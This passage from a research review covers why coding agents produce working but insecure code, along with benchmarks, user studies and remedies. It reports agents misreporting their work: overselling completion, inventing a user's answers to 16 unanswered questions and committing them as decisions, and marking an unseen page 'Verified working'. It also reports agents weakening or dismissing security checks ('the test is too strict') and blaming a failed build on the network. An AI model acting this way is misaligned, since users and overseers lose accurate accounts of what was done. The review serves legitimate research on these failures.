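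Automated tests can do some of the checking for people who don't read code, but many projects have none. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 GitHub projects whose owners describe them as vibe-coded. Of these, 52.8% contained tests, compared with around 90% of popular projects. This is a demanding comparison, because a small personal project may not need tests. The share of vibe-coded projects with tests rose from 42.9% in 2025 to 57.4% in 2026 and reached 72.2% late in the year. The increase is good for reliability, but tests of ordinary behaviour do little to catch security flaws.

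### When the agent says it is finished

Users who don't read the code depend on the agent's account of what it did. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce estimates that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Overselling means leading the user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than the agent had grounds to say.

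In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned no answers to any of the 16 questions. The agent made up an answer to each one, recorded them in a file as the user's decisions, and committed the file. The user noticed only because they could not remember being asked anything.

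The 1.8% covers only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live or a false report hiding a critical security flaw. Overselling of all kinds must be more common. In a milder case that Transluce describes but does not count, an agent listed a new link in a website's menu under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

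A language model judged the sessions, and the researchers refined its instructions mainly to avoid false accusations in severe cases. They also found it hard to detect agents that misled users by omission. Both points suggest the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, though it has the same population limits as the rest of SWE-chat. The estimate also doesn't measure how often an agent leaves a flaw it has not detected, which can make the application vulnerable even when the agent's report is honest.

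### Do assistants make people write less secure code?

Unlike the earlier studies in this section, the often-cited *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compares people with and without AI help on the same tasks. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of short programming problems. They randomly assigned 33 of them access to Codex, an early OpenAI coding model (not the harness of the same name). The other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

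The group with the assistant did worse on security in four of the five problems the researchers analysed. One problem was to open files from a single folder and refuse access to anything outside it, which is close to the document importer's task. Of those with the assistant, 12% solved it securely, compared with 29% of those without. On a database problem, 36% of the assisted answers allowed SQL injection, compared with 7% of the unassisted answers.

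Participants with the assistant were nevertheless more confident, on average, that their answers were secure. Among them, those who trusted the assistant least tended to write the most secure code. On the folder problem, participants with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 out of 5, and those with insecure answers rated it at 4.0.

The study's evidence for harm was weaker than its reputation. When Perry and colleagues combined the five problems and adjusted for experience, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person could change its percentages by about seven points.

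Two larger or more recent experiments did not find that assistants made code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 developers, including freelancers, to write a small web application with accounts and passwords. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers checked the working applications for five kinds of flaw and gave a point for each one avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one.

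The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but they were in the opposite direction from Perry and colleagues' result. Insecure password storage was about half as common with Gemini as without it. Nearly every application in all three groups was vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and having Gemini did not make up for a lack of experience.

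In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professionals attempt one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to get a user's permission to read data from their Gmail account. Copilot raised the share of working solutions to the Gmail task from 45% to 91%, but no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, for example, nobody checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could have posed as the server.

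Most participants believed their code was secure, with or without Copilot. They recognised that a solution was insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Overconfidence about security is therefore still common, but the newer study gives no firm evidence that Copilot causes it.

The newer results may differ because the assistants had improved, or because most participants were working developers instead of students. Either way, they are only indirect evidence about vibe coding. Both teams told participants that security mattered, which can change the outcome. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, found that developers using AI tools put convenience first unless their instructions explicitly asked for security. The participants also did much of the work themselves. In Jost and colleagues'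 experiment, those with Gemini reported adopting a little over half of its suggestions, whereas a vibe coder adopts nearly all of them.

Agents may also leave users less able to check the code they accept. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared coding agents with chatbots in a study of 59 computer science students. Students with agents were productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder for them to extend later. The study did not measure security, but someone who cannot explain how a program works is unlikely to notice that it lacks a security check.

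### The price of reading everything

Having an expert read all the code would catch more flaws, but it costs far more than generating the code. Assuming half an hour per solution at $100 an hour, Haynes estimated that reviewing Claude Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions in the Agent Security League would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for computing. Review would still cost more under a wide range of assumptions. The computing cost about $4.30 per working solution, so at $100 an hour, review would be cheaper only if it took less than three minutes per solution. The average reference solution in SusVibes is 175 lines long. The estimate also excludes the cost of repairing the 89 solutions that worked but were vulnerable.

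Better models raise the total cost of review, as Haynes argues, because they produce more working code for people to read, but they do not raise the cost per secure solution. Under the same assumptions, Claude Opus 5's run cost $1,116 in computing and $6,600 in review, or about $133 for each of its 58 secure solutions. Fable 5.1's run cost about $126 for each of its 67. The computing cost per secure solution nearly halved from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, but the full cost fell by only about 5% because review makes up most of it.

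Functional tests cannot shorten the list of solutions to review, as one of the League's tasks illustrates. The task comes from the compiler for Vyper, a language for blockchain programs. The compiler stores an array, or list of values, as a length followed by the values. Before a program uses a position in the array, it checks the position against the length to make sure the position is not past the end.

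The flaw appeared when a program assigned an array a new value that referred to the same array. The compiler's code stored the new length before copying the values, so during the copying the check could use the new length and accept a position past the end of the old array. The developers fixed this by copying the values before storing the length. Fable 5.1 also got the order right.

According to Haynes, all of the project's functional tests still pass if someone swaps those two steps back. A reviewer would see two lines that both belong there, and would have to think of an array that refers to itself to realise that their order matters.

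## Why do agents write code that works but is insecure?

When an agent leaves out a security check, the model behind it can often find the flaw if asked to review the code. In two studies, models found the flaw in their own vulnerable code 70% to 79% of the time. It is less clear why they don't add the check while writing. Researchers have pointed to requests that don't mention security, insecure code elsewhere in the project, pressure to get the code working, and training that rewards only passing tests. A controlled experiment supports the explanation about existing code, but the one about training is still a conjecture.

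### What the request leaves out

The requests in LSCBench never mention security, so the agent has to supply any security rule itself. Wu and colleagues grouped the benchmark's 24 weakness types into eight families by what a programmer must do to prevent them. The results below combine all six models, with rates in percent.

| Family | Scenarios | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
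| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3 | 44 |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3 | 27 |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9 | 28 |
| Deserialization (turning stored data back into program objects) | 7 | 19.0 | 20 |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3 | 20 |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6 | 17 |
| Server-side request forgery (making a server fetch something it should not) | 7 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7 | 1 |

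The 0.7% for information exposure is a single secure solution in 144 attempts.

Wu and colleagues argue that agents add the checks that are part of careful coding but miss rules about how people may use the program. In the libheif task, for example, a secure solution needed only a loop that stops when a list is empty. Programmers often write loops that way anyway, and Qwen3.8-Max did so even though its recorded steps contain no discussion of images with an empty list.

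Such habits don't help with rules about who may act, which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse. In one task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server, the agent had to write a function that fetches whatever a given address points to, including files on the server. The developers' fix refuses any file outside the model folder, but all six models wrote code that reads any file the server can open. Nothing inside the function shows that a stranger may supply the address. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its version only with files inside the permitted folder.

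This reading fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. Within the injection family, the joint pass rate was 35% for operating-system commands and only 5% for code injection, although both require the program to keep a user's text from running as instructions. Access control, the clearest case of a rule about who may do what, still scored higher than input validation. The two lowest families have only 15 scenarios in total, and in one of those scenarios, the syft task, the wording of the request encouraged the flaw. Programming language may also matter, because 21 of the 24 memory-safety scenarios are in C or C++.

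Silence about security appears to be only part of the problem. Wu and colleagues tested a general security reminder, which raised most models' joint rates, but information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom of the weakness families. To avoid those weaknesses, the agent apparently needs to work out the particular rule, not just know that security matters.

### A careful agent and a YAML file

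In another LSCBench task, the agent rebuilds the part of a Java application that exports settings as an archive of YAML files and imports them again. YAML is a plain-text format for names and values. The request requires the importer to parse each file "as YAML into a mapping" and leaves the details to the agent. If a file names a Java class, the Java library's default parser will create an object of that class. An attacker can therefore upload a file that makes the server create files or contact another machine. The library has a safe mode that rejects such files.

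Kimi K3 worked carefully on this task. It read the specification and eleven other files, wrote a 207-line class and found a way to compile the project without network access. It then wrote 27 checks of its own. While running them, it found that a corrupt archive produced a success message with nothing imported, although the request called for an error. It fixed this, added six more checks and submitted the code once all 33 passed. The importer passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the default parser.

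The agent tested ordinary archives and a damaged one, but not a malicious one. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the flaw. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice of parser, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe mode. All of the agents received the same request, so what it omitted cannot fully explain why some left the flaw in.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

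Kimi K3 may not have known about the danger, or it may have known but not thought of it. Patir and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by measuring knowledge directly. They took 456 rules from OWASP and CERT, two public sources of secure-coding advice, and had a language model turn them into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions cover what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. In one, a program returns another user's profile without checking permission, and the correct answer identifies the cause.

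The four models in the main comparison had average knowledge scores between 86% and 97%, depending on the source of the rules. They had the most trouble explaining why low-level C and C++ rules matter. Their knowledge scores were higher than their joint pass rates by 47.9 percentage points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench, a difference that Patir and colleagues call the knowledge–actuation gap.

Much of that gap comes from broken code, so it is fairer to compare the knowledge score with the share of working code that is secure. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had a knowledge score of 92%, and 71% of its working code on CWEval was secure. In the Codex harness that share rose to 95%, which closes the gap on these small tasks. On BaxBench, a gap of about 20 points remained even with the harness. The knowledge and code scores still differ in kind, because a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by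 guessing but is unlikely to produce a secure program that way.

Models with higher knowledge scores tend to write secure code more often. Patir and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.75 between knowledge scores and joint pass rates across 18 combinations of model, method and benchmark. But these combinations involve only four different knowledge scores, so they provide much less independent evidence than 18 separate data points would. In a separate check with ten models, the correlation was 0.71 on CWEval (p = 0.025) and 0.63 on BaxBench (p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance).

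Nine of those ten models had knowledge scores between 88% and 92%, but their joint pass rates on CWEval ranged from 29% to 61%, so something other than knowledge must account for most of the difference among them. The correlation also doesn't show that knowledge produces secure code, because a more capable model would probably do better at both.

To see where knowledge gets lost, Patir and colleagues checked whether each working program followed a principle that should stop the attack, and whether the attack failed. This gives four categories, with broken code counted separately:

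| | The attack fails | The attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The code follows the principle | Principled success: a database query keeps the user's text separate from the command | Compliant but vulnerable: the code validates a response header but lets line breaks through |
| The code does not follow it | Secure by other means: an unpacker confines files to a folder, but not by the method the researchers expected | Actuation failure: a page displays a user's text without making it harmless |

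The header example is the most informative. The model, which had special training in secure coding, checked that the text was valid UTF-8, a standard character encoding. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the check could not stop the attack, which was the same kind as in SusVibes's Buildbot task. The model was right to validate the input, but that principle does not specify what to look for.

This category had 287 results, and 1,100 others were secure by other means. These counts are rough because language models judged whether the code followed the principles, and a human check found them right about 82% of the time. Some of the 1,100 may also have used valid defences that were missing from the researchers' list.

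### What models notice when someone asks

A more direct test is to ask a model about code it has just written. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave 89 programs they had proved vulnerable back to the models that wrote them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of them as vulnerable (78.7%). Since the test included no safe programs, it doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag safe code.

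In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked three agents a more neutral question, whether the code contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Yet when they had finished the work, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in only 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did.

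Even a neutral question is a hint that something may be wrong. Without an outside prompt, a model may reread its draft and still miss the problem, as in a case that *SecReason* (2026) describes. For a broader measure of what agents notice while they work, Deng and colleagues reconstructed the situations in which 70 real flaws had arisen and had agents repeat the tasks. The flaw came back in 434 of 1,680 runs, and the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk in only 90 of those 434 (20.7%). In those 90 runs, it often wrote a warning or a comment instead of fixing the code.

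These studies used different models and tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They suggest that a model can usually recognise the flaw but seldom takes it into account while writing code. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found in SusVibes that agents with secure solutions had identified the relevant weakness types more often than agents whose solutions worked but were insecure.

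An agent can consider a risk and still write insecure code. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions on SusVibes. Planning for the specific risk had a correlation of only 0.29 with passing the security tests, and testing for it had a correlation of only 0.20. Writing a control against the risk had a higher correlation of 0.47, as expected, since the tests check for such a control.

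### Copying the code next door

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents why they had written the code that way, in 76.5% of their answers the agents cited similar code elsewhere in the project that had a similar flaw. This may not be the real reason, since the agents gave it afterwards, but the study's main experiment supports it.

One experiment used 20 tasks from five C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to write a missing piece of code where a safety check mattered, and the project contained similar code elsewhere. The agent received the same request in two versions of the project, one where the similar code included the check and one where it did not. The share of solutions that compiled and withstood the known attack was on average 35.4 percentage points lower across five models in the version without the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%.

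These are memory-safety flaws, the type that agents secured against most often in LSCBench. Agents can therefore leave out a check when the surrounding code lacks it, even one that seems to come naturally with careful coding.

The effect is probably smaller in most projects, because Sun and colleagues chose tasks with closely related code nearby. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web backends in a folder that already held unrelated applications. The joint pass rate was on average 3.4 points lower than in an empty folder when those applications were insecure, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

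Copying the conventions of existing code can cause harm even when that code is sound. In the syft task in LSCBench, GLM-5.3 followed the convention used for neighbouring settings, which was harmless for them but exposed the password.

### Forgetting, priorities and ignorance

Benchmark tasks usually end after one request, so they reveal little about flaws that develop as a project grows. Deng and colleagues traced the 1,186 flaws from their audit of live applications back through the code, its history and its comments. Two of the researchers labelled each flaw by how it arose. They identified eight failure modes in three classes: memory (13.5% of flaws), objectives (23.1%) and knowledge (63.4%).

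| Class | Failure mode | Share of flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | 9.3% | The agent adds an access check to new functions and leaves 11 older ones open |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | 4.2% | A note promises a password check later, and the site goes live without one |
| Objectives | Demo-oriented design | 14.7% | The site stores login tokens in an easily reversible form, marked "for demo" |
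| Objectives | Function-fix side effects | 8.4% | To get around a login error, the agent adds a second login with a fixed password |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | 0.8% | The project's instructions tell the agent to put a secret key in the code, hidden by a simple letter cipher |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | 1.1% | The code calls an encryption function that does not exist, then carries on without encryption |
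| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | 55.5% | A page displays data from another service without making it harmless |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | 6.1% | The agent exports database backups, and the user uploads them to a public repository |

More than half of the flaws fall under "hidden security rules", where the code breaks a rule that the request did not state. LSCBench tests for the same gap, but these flaws were in applications people were using. Finished code alone does not show whether the agent was unaware of a rule or knew it and did not apply it, though the review experiments suggest that the second is common.

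The memory and objectives classes are probably undercounted for a related reason. Researchers can recognise a forgotten promise from a note the agent left, or a shortcut taken for a demo from a comment that mentions it. Without these traces, the same flaw could look like a hidden rule the agent missed. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem for insecure instructions, which they could count only when they remained in the project's files.

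Pressure to make an error disappear may be especially likely to lead agents to write insecure code. When tasks were repeated with the default harness, a mid-range model and a short request, the flaw came back in 13 of 27 runs where the original agent had weakened security to fix a visible error, compared with 16 of 66 runs for hidden security rules. However, the 27 runs cover only nine flaws.

### Rewards for passing tests

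Wu and colleagues suggest that agents neglect unstated rules, and that one reason could be that developers focus on training them to pass tests. LSCBench did not test this explanation.

The idea is plausible. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded. According to *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), such training for code has mainly targeted correct function or efficiency. If the reward depends only on functional tests, a careless document importer gets the same reward as a careful one, so training doesn't favor the careful version. Training could even discourage the security check if an overly strict check sometimes made a functional test fail.

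In Endor Labs' results for 2026, the share of working code that was secure rose along with the functional pass rate, which is evidence against the claim that recent training has made agents less secure overall. The results don't show whether rewarding agents only for working code makes them less secure, because developers may also have trained those models for security.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model, with a reward of 0.5 for code that worked and 1 for code that was also secure. They did not train a version rewarded only for working code, so their results don't isolate the effect of that kind of training. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one rewarded only for working code and the other also rewarded for security, and compare them with the original on features that all three got working.

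### Models fail in different ways

The LSCBench experts' audit of failed attempts found a different pattern in each model:

- Kimi K3 did what the request spelled out and little else. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it talked itself out of fixing it, for example by deciding that "the test is too strict".
- GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when the request was ambiguous. It also wrote checks that the program never used.
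- DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out basic defences and wrote validation that validated nothing. On the YAML task it blamed a failed build on the network and submitted code that did not compile.
- Qwen3.8-Max wrote first and ran the code later. Most of its failures were programs that froze or became extremely slow.
- GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced remembered flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol also occasionally loosened a strict check.

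The experts give no counts for these patterns, so it is unclear how many of a model's 20 failures fit the pattern described for it. The attempts also include code that did not work at all. Still, the audit suggests that a single explanation is unlikely to cover every model. Kimi K3's behaviour fits the idea that agents put the stated function first. Copying a remembered flaw also results from training, but it comes from the code a model learned from and does not require a reward for passing tests.

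### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations overlap because most start from a request that omits a security rule. They differ on why the agent doesn't supply that rule.

Lack of knowledge cannot be the only reason agents write insecure code. Deng and colleagues ran each task three times under each set of conditions, and in 22% of cases the same agent avoided the flaw on some tries and repeated it on others. An agent whose model had never learned the relevant security rule would be unlikely to follow it even some of the time.

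A few more tests would narrow down the cause of a single flaw such as the one in Kimi K3's importer. If the model reviewed its finished code and still did not flag the parser, it probably lacked knowledge of the danger. If it switched to the safe mode when told that strangers could upload archives, it had lacked information about how people would use the program. If it switched only when other code in the project used the safe mode, it was following that code. Wu and colleagues did not try these variations, and Kimi K3 was not among the four models they ran again with a security reminder.

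Testing whether agents forget earlier decisions requires a longer test. Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 requests would be suitable if they included security tests. An agent that forgets earlier decisions should do worse on a late request that depends on a check from an early request than on the same request when it can see that check directly.

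## Does asking for secure code, or training for it, solve the problem?

If agents often know a security rule but fail to apply it, reminding them should help, and it does, though by widely varying amounts. On LSCBench, one sentence about security raised the joint pass rate of three of four models by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points. On SusVibes, more specific hints raised it by only about three points, and with one of them, the number of working features fell by more than the number of secure ones rose. Training and automatic checks have also raised joint pass rates, but mainly for smaller models or on small tasks.

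### Naming the weakness in SusVibes

Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of hint with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet, each added to the general security reminder that every SusVibes agent received. The first was a list describing every weakness type in the benchmark. Before changing any code, the agent had to pick the most relevant types and save its choices in a file. It then had to guard against them as it worked. The second hint was the weakness type the task was testing for, which a real user would rarely know.

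| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code | Working but vulnerable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% | 84 |
| Agent lists likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% | 66 |
| Researchers name the true weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% | 75 |

When the agent made its own list, the number of secure features rose from 22 to 27, but the number of working ones fell from 106 to 93. These are net changes. Zhao and colleagues compared results task by task and found that vulnerable solutions became more likely to turn secure, while secure ones became more likely to stop working. They suggest that the agent sometimes focused so much on security that it missed a functional requirement or an edge case.

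This tradeoff may be better for a vibe coder than it seems, because users usually notice when a feature is broken and can ask again, while a vulnerable feature looks finished. Someone who kept every working feature would have kept 66 vulnerable ones instead of 84.

All of these differences are small enough to be partly chance. When Endor Labs reran the same agent without a hint, its functional rate shifted by six points and its joint rate by three. The trial is stronger evidence that hints fall far short of a solution. Even when given the true weakness type, the agent wrote 103 working features, of which 75 were vulnerable.

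Part of the difficulty is that a weakness label such as "improper input validation" doesn't specify which input to check or what to look for. The agent chose an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, although most tasks involve only one. Its choices covered 67% of the true types when the code was secure, and still covered 56% when the code worked but was vulnerable.

### One sentence in LSCBench

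Wu and colleagues reran four of their six models on all 450 tasks, with one added sentence asking for code that met the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Each cell shows the rate without and with this sentence, in percent.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 | 28 → 53 |
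| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 | 24 → 44 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 | 25 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 | 24 → 27 |

With the reminder, slightly more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was secure. The number of tasks on which its code worked but was vulnerable fell from 290 to about 186. That is a large improvement for a one-sentence reminder, but 186 is still two out of five tasks. Wu and colleagues emphasise that most tasks remained insecure even with the reminder, which is true when the total includes tasks on which the code did not work.

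The reminder helped most with weaknesses that have a well-known defence. For the three models that responded to it, the joint rate reached about 50% on deserialization, path handling and memory safety, while the rates for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models still lack some knowledge of secure coding, although a general reminder also leaves out which data is private and which addresses to refuse.

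### Why the two trials disagree

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the baseline. Wu and colleagues compared a request that never mentioned security with one that did, while Zhao and colleagues compared a general security reminder with the same reminder plus a hint. If most of the benefit comes from mentioning security at all, the SusVibes agent already had that benefit before it received a hint. This could explain why the hints added so little, but not why only 21% of the agent's working code was secure with the reminder.

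Newer models could account for that, since Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test, running GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 186 SusVibes tasks. The model passed the functional tests on 84.4% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 21.5%, so about 25% of its working code was secure. The figure was 30% in Endor Labs' rankings and 53% on LSCBench, both with a security reminder. A newer model therefore gets many more SusVibes features working, but most of the difference in security remains. The reminder also had little effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another 2026 model.

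The remaining possible explanation is a difference in the tasks. The flaws in SusVibes may be harder to anticipate. Its use of Python is probably not the cause, because agents secured LSCBench's Python tasks nearly as often as its C tasks, which they secured most often of the seven languages. LSCBench also describes the wanted function in much more detail, which might let an agent think more about security when asked, though neither team tested this.

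The prompts differ too. LSCBench's sentence mentions function and security together. The self-selection prompt added a long catalogue and required an extra file, which may have distracted the agent from the feature. Naming the true weakness took one short line and reduced the number of working features by only three. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give one agent the same tasks with no mention of security, with a general reminder, and with a specific hint, and repeat each condition several times.

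### What helped when agents repeated real mistakes

Deng and colleagues compared a wider range of measures in the experiment where agents repeated the tasks that had led to 70 flaws in live applications. The baseline condition gave GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family, a short request like one a non-expert might write. Every other condition changed one thing. Each condition had 210 runs, three per flaw.

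| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Ask for code that is ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Add security-hardening instructions to the harness | 25 | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Use the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Use the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
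| Write a detailed request with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, although the phrase does not refer to security. The effect was largest for rules not stated in the request, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs instead of 16. The hardening instructions, a published file of security guidance that the agent could consult, reduced the number in the same group to 6. They made no difference to forgotten obligations, such as a password check postponed in a note in the code.

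Moving from Luna to Terra, a stronger model, cut the rate by almost 14 points, but moving to Sol, which is stronger still, did not reduce it further. Asking the agent to review its changes also had little effect, even though models find most of their own flaws when someone shows them the finished code and asks. The agent may have treated the instruction as a request to check that the feature worked.

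Detailed technical requests made security worse. According to Deng and colleagues, the agent followed the longer instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. They advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. The details may also have steered the agent towards the original design, as the request did in SecureVibeBench's rawspeed task.

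Deng and colleagues checked only whether the flaw had returned. They did not count new flaws, and they report no functional pass rate. An agent that failed to build the feature would therefore count as having avoided the flaw, so the table cannot show a loss of function like the one in SusVibes.

Making agents more aware of risks would not be enough either. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had acknowledged the risk but still delivered the vulnerable code. Deng and colleagues recommend, but did not test, having the harness stop an agent from finishing while a risk it has identified is unresolved. Such a block would suit vibe coding better than a warning, which the user may never read.

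### Training models to write secure code

A prompt helps only when somebody includes it. Training could make secure code the default, and two projects from 2026 tested this on whole repositories. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model, with a method called SecureVibe. The model first learned from examples of four kinds of work:

- building a feature from an ordinary request
- building one with a hint about the risk
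- identifying the risks before writing any code
- writing tests that distinguish a vulnerable version from a secure one

In one variant of the next stage, the model attempted tasks without a hint. A copy of the model was then shown a hint about the flaw and predicted what it would have written at each point in the attempt. Training moved the original model towards those predictions, to make it behave as if it had seen the hint.

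Wang and colleagues then tested the model on 78 SusVibes tasks whose weakness types were absent from the training data. Training raised the number of working solutions from 16 to 30, and the number of those that were also secure from 6 to 15. The model also improved on ordinary programming tasks, with its SWE-bench Verified score rising from 60.9% to 64.7%. But because it completed more tasks, a user who accepted every working solution would have ended up with 15 vulnerable features instead of 10.

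The gain was much smaller on another set of 100 repository tasks, where the joint rate rose from 13.3% to 15.3%. On those tasks, the share of working solutions fell two points from the previous stage to the hint-guided stage, but it stayed higher than before any training. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to too much focus on security, and they see the same tradeoff in SusVibes.

The content of the training examples also matters. Training only on solutions that both worked and were secure raised the functional rate on those 100 tasks by 3.7 points but lowered the joint rate by 4. Wang and colleagues think the model learned to reproduce the features but not what made the code secure.

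The second project, *AuraForge*, shares a lead author with SecureVibe and several authors with SusVibes. It turns published security fixes into training tasks and has an agent write new security tests for them, because the developers' own tests often reject valid defences that differ from the original fix. On a sample of secure solutions, the developers' tests wrongly rejected 16.7% and the new tests 2.8%. Both sets of tests caught about 98% of the vulnerable solutions.

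The researchers used these tests to select secure solutions written by a larger model, then trained the much smaller Qwen 3.5 4B on them. Its functional pass rate on SusVibes rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, and its joint rate from 2.1% to 5.9%. It built 28 more working features, including 7 more that were also secure. The secure share of its working code rose only from 17% to 21%, so the model mostly got better at building features that work.

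Both projects trained models far less capable than the leading agents. A small model has a lot of room to improve when trained on better examples of feature work, so the results do not show how much the same training would help a model that already gets 90% of its features working.

### Checking the code after the model writes it

Automatic checks could catch some flaws without human review. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes SecGent, a system that writes its own tests. It first finds five entries in the CWE catalogue that may apply to the task. One agent writes a functional test and a security test, and then a second agent writes the code without seeing them. If the code fails either test, the agent attempts a repair, and the system keeps the repair only if it improves one result without worsening the other.

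One CWEval task shows why both tests are necessary. The model had to write a function that stores a user's text in the header of a web response, where line breaks are dangerous, as in SusVibes's Buildbot task. Qwen3-Coder-30B's plain answer checked nothing. When the model received the catalogue entries but no tests, its code was too strict. It accepted only a single language code in the language field, so it rejected the ordinary list "en-US, en;q=0.9". The SecGent version rejected only line breaks.

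With Claude Sonnet 5.5, SecGent reached a joint pass rate of 92.1% on CWEval, 6.2% better than Claude Code with a security-focused prompt. Repairs improved the joint rate by up to 6.7% over a first draft, mainly by making broken code work again. But CWEval's tasks are small, and Claude Code's score was already above 85%, which left little room for improvement.

A reviewing agent can also read the code instead of running tests. In *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), separate agents plan the function, advise on security, write the code and review it. On CWEval, this raised GPT-4o's joint rate from 50.4% to 70.6% and lowered its functional rate by less than one point. Gemini 2.5 Flash's functional rate fell by 7.6 points. An older method that supplied security guidelines cut GPT-4o's functional rate much more, from 80.7% to 33.6%. Yu and colleagues also report gains of 10 to 11 points on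 BaxBench. Neither they nor Al Mamun and Uddin tested their systems on features in existing repositories.

Feedback from static analysis is easier to get. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that showing DeepSeek-V4.1-flash the analyser's alerts as it wrote code raised its joint rate from 52.5% to 64.4% on the RiskyPy benchmark. In *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), however, static analysis missed 40% of the working solutions that a real attack broke, and it raised alerts on 27% of those that withstood the attack. An agent could therefore repair its code until the alerts stopped and still deliver a vulnerable program.

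In a repository, unlike in CWEval's short functions, the agent may also have to find a safeguard that the project already contains, such as a function that sanitizes text. In *A.S.E 2.0*, agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs because they searched mostly for code related to the requested function. The code was more often secure in runs where the agent saw the safeguard.
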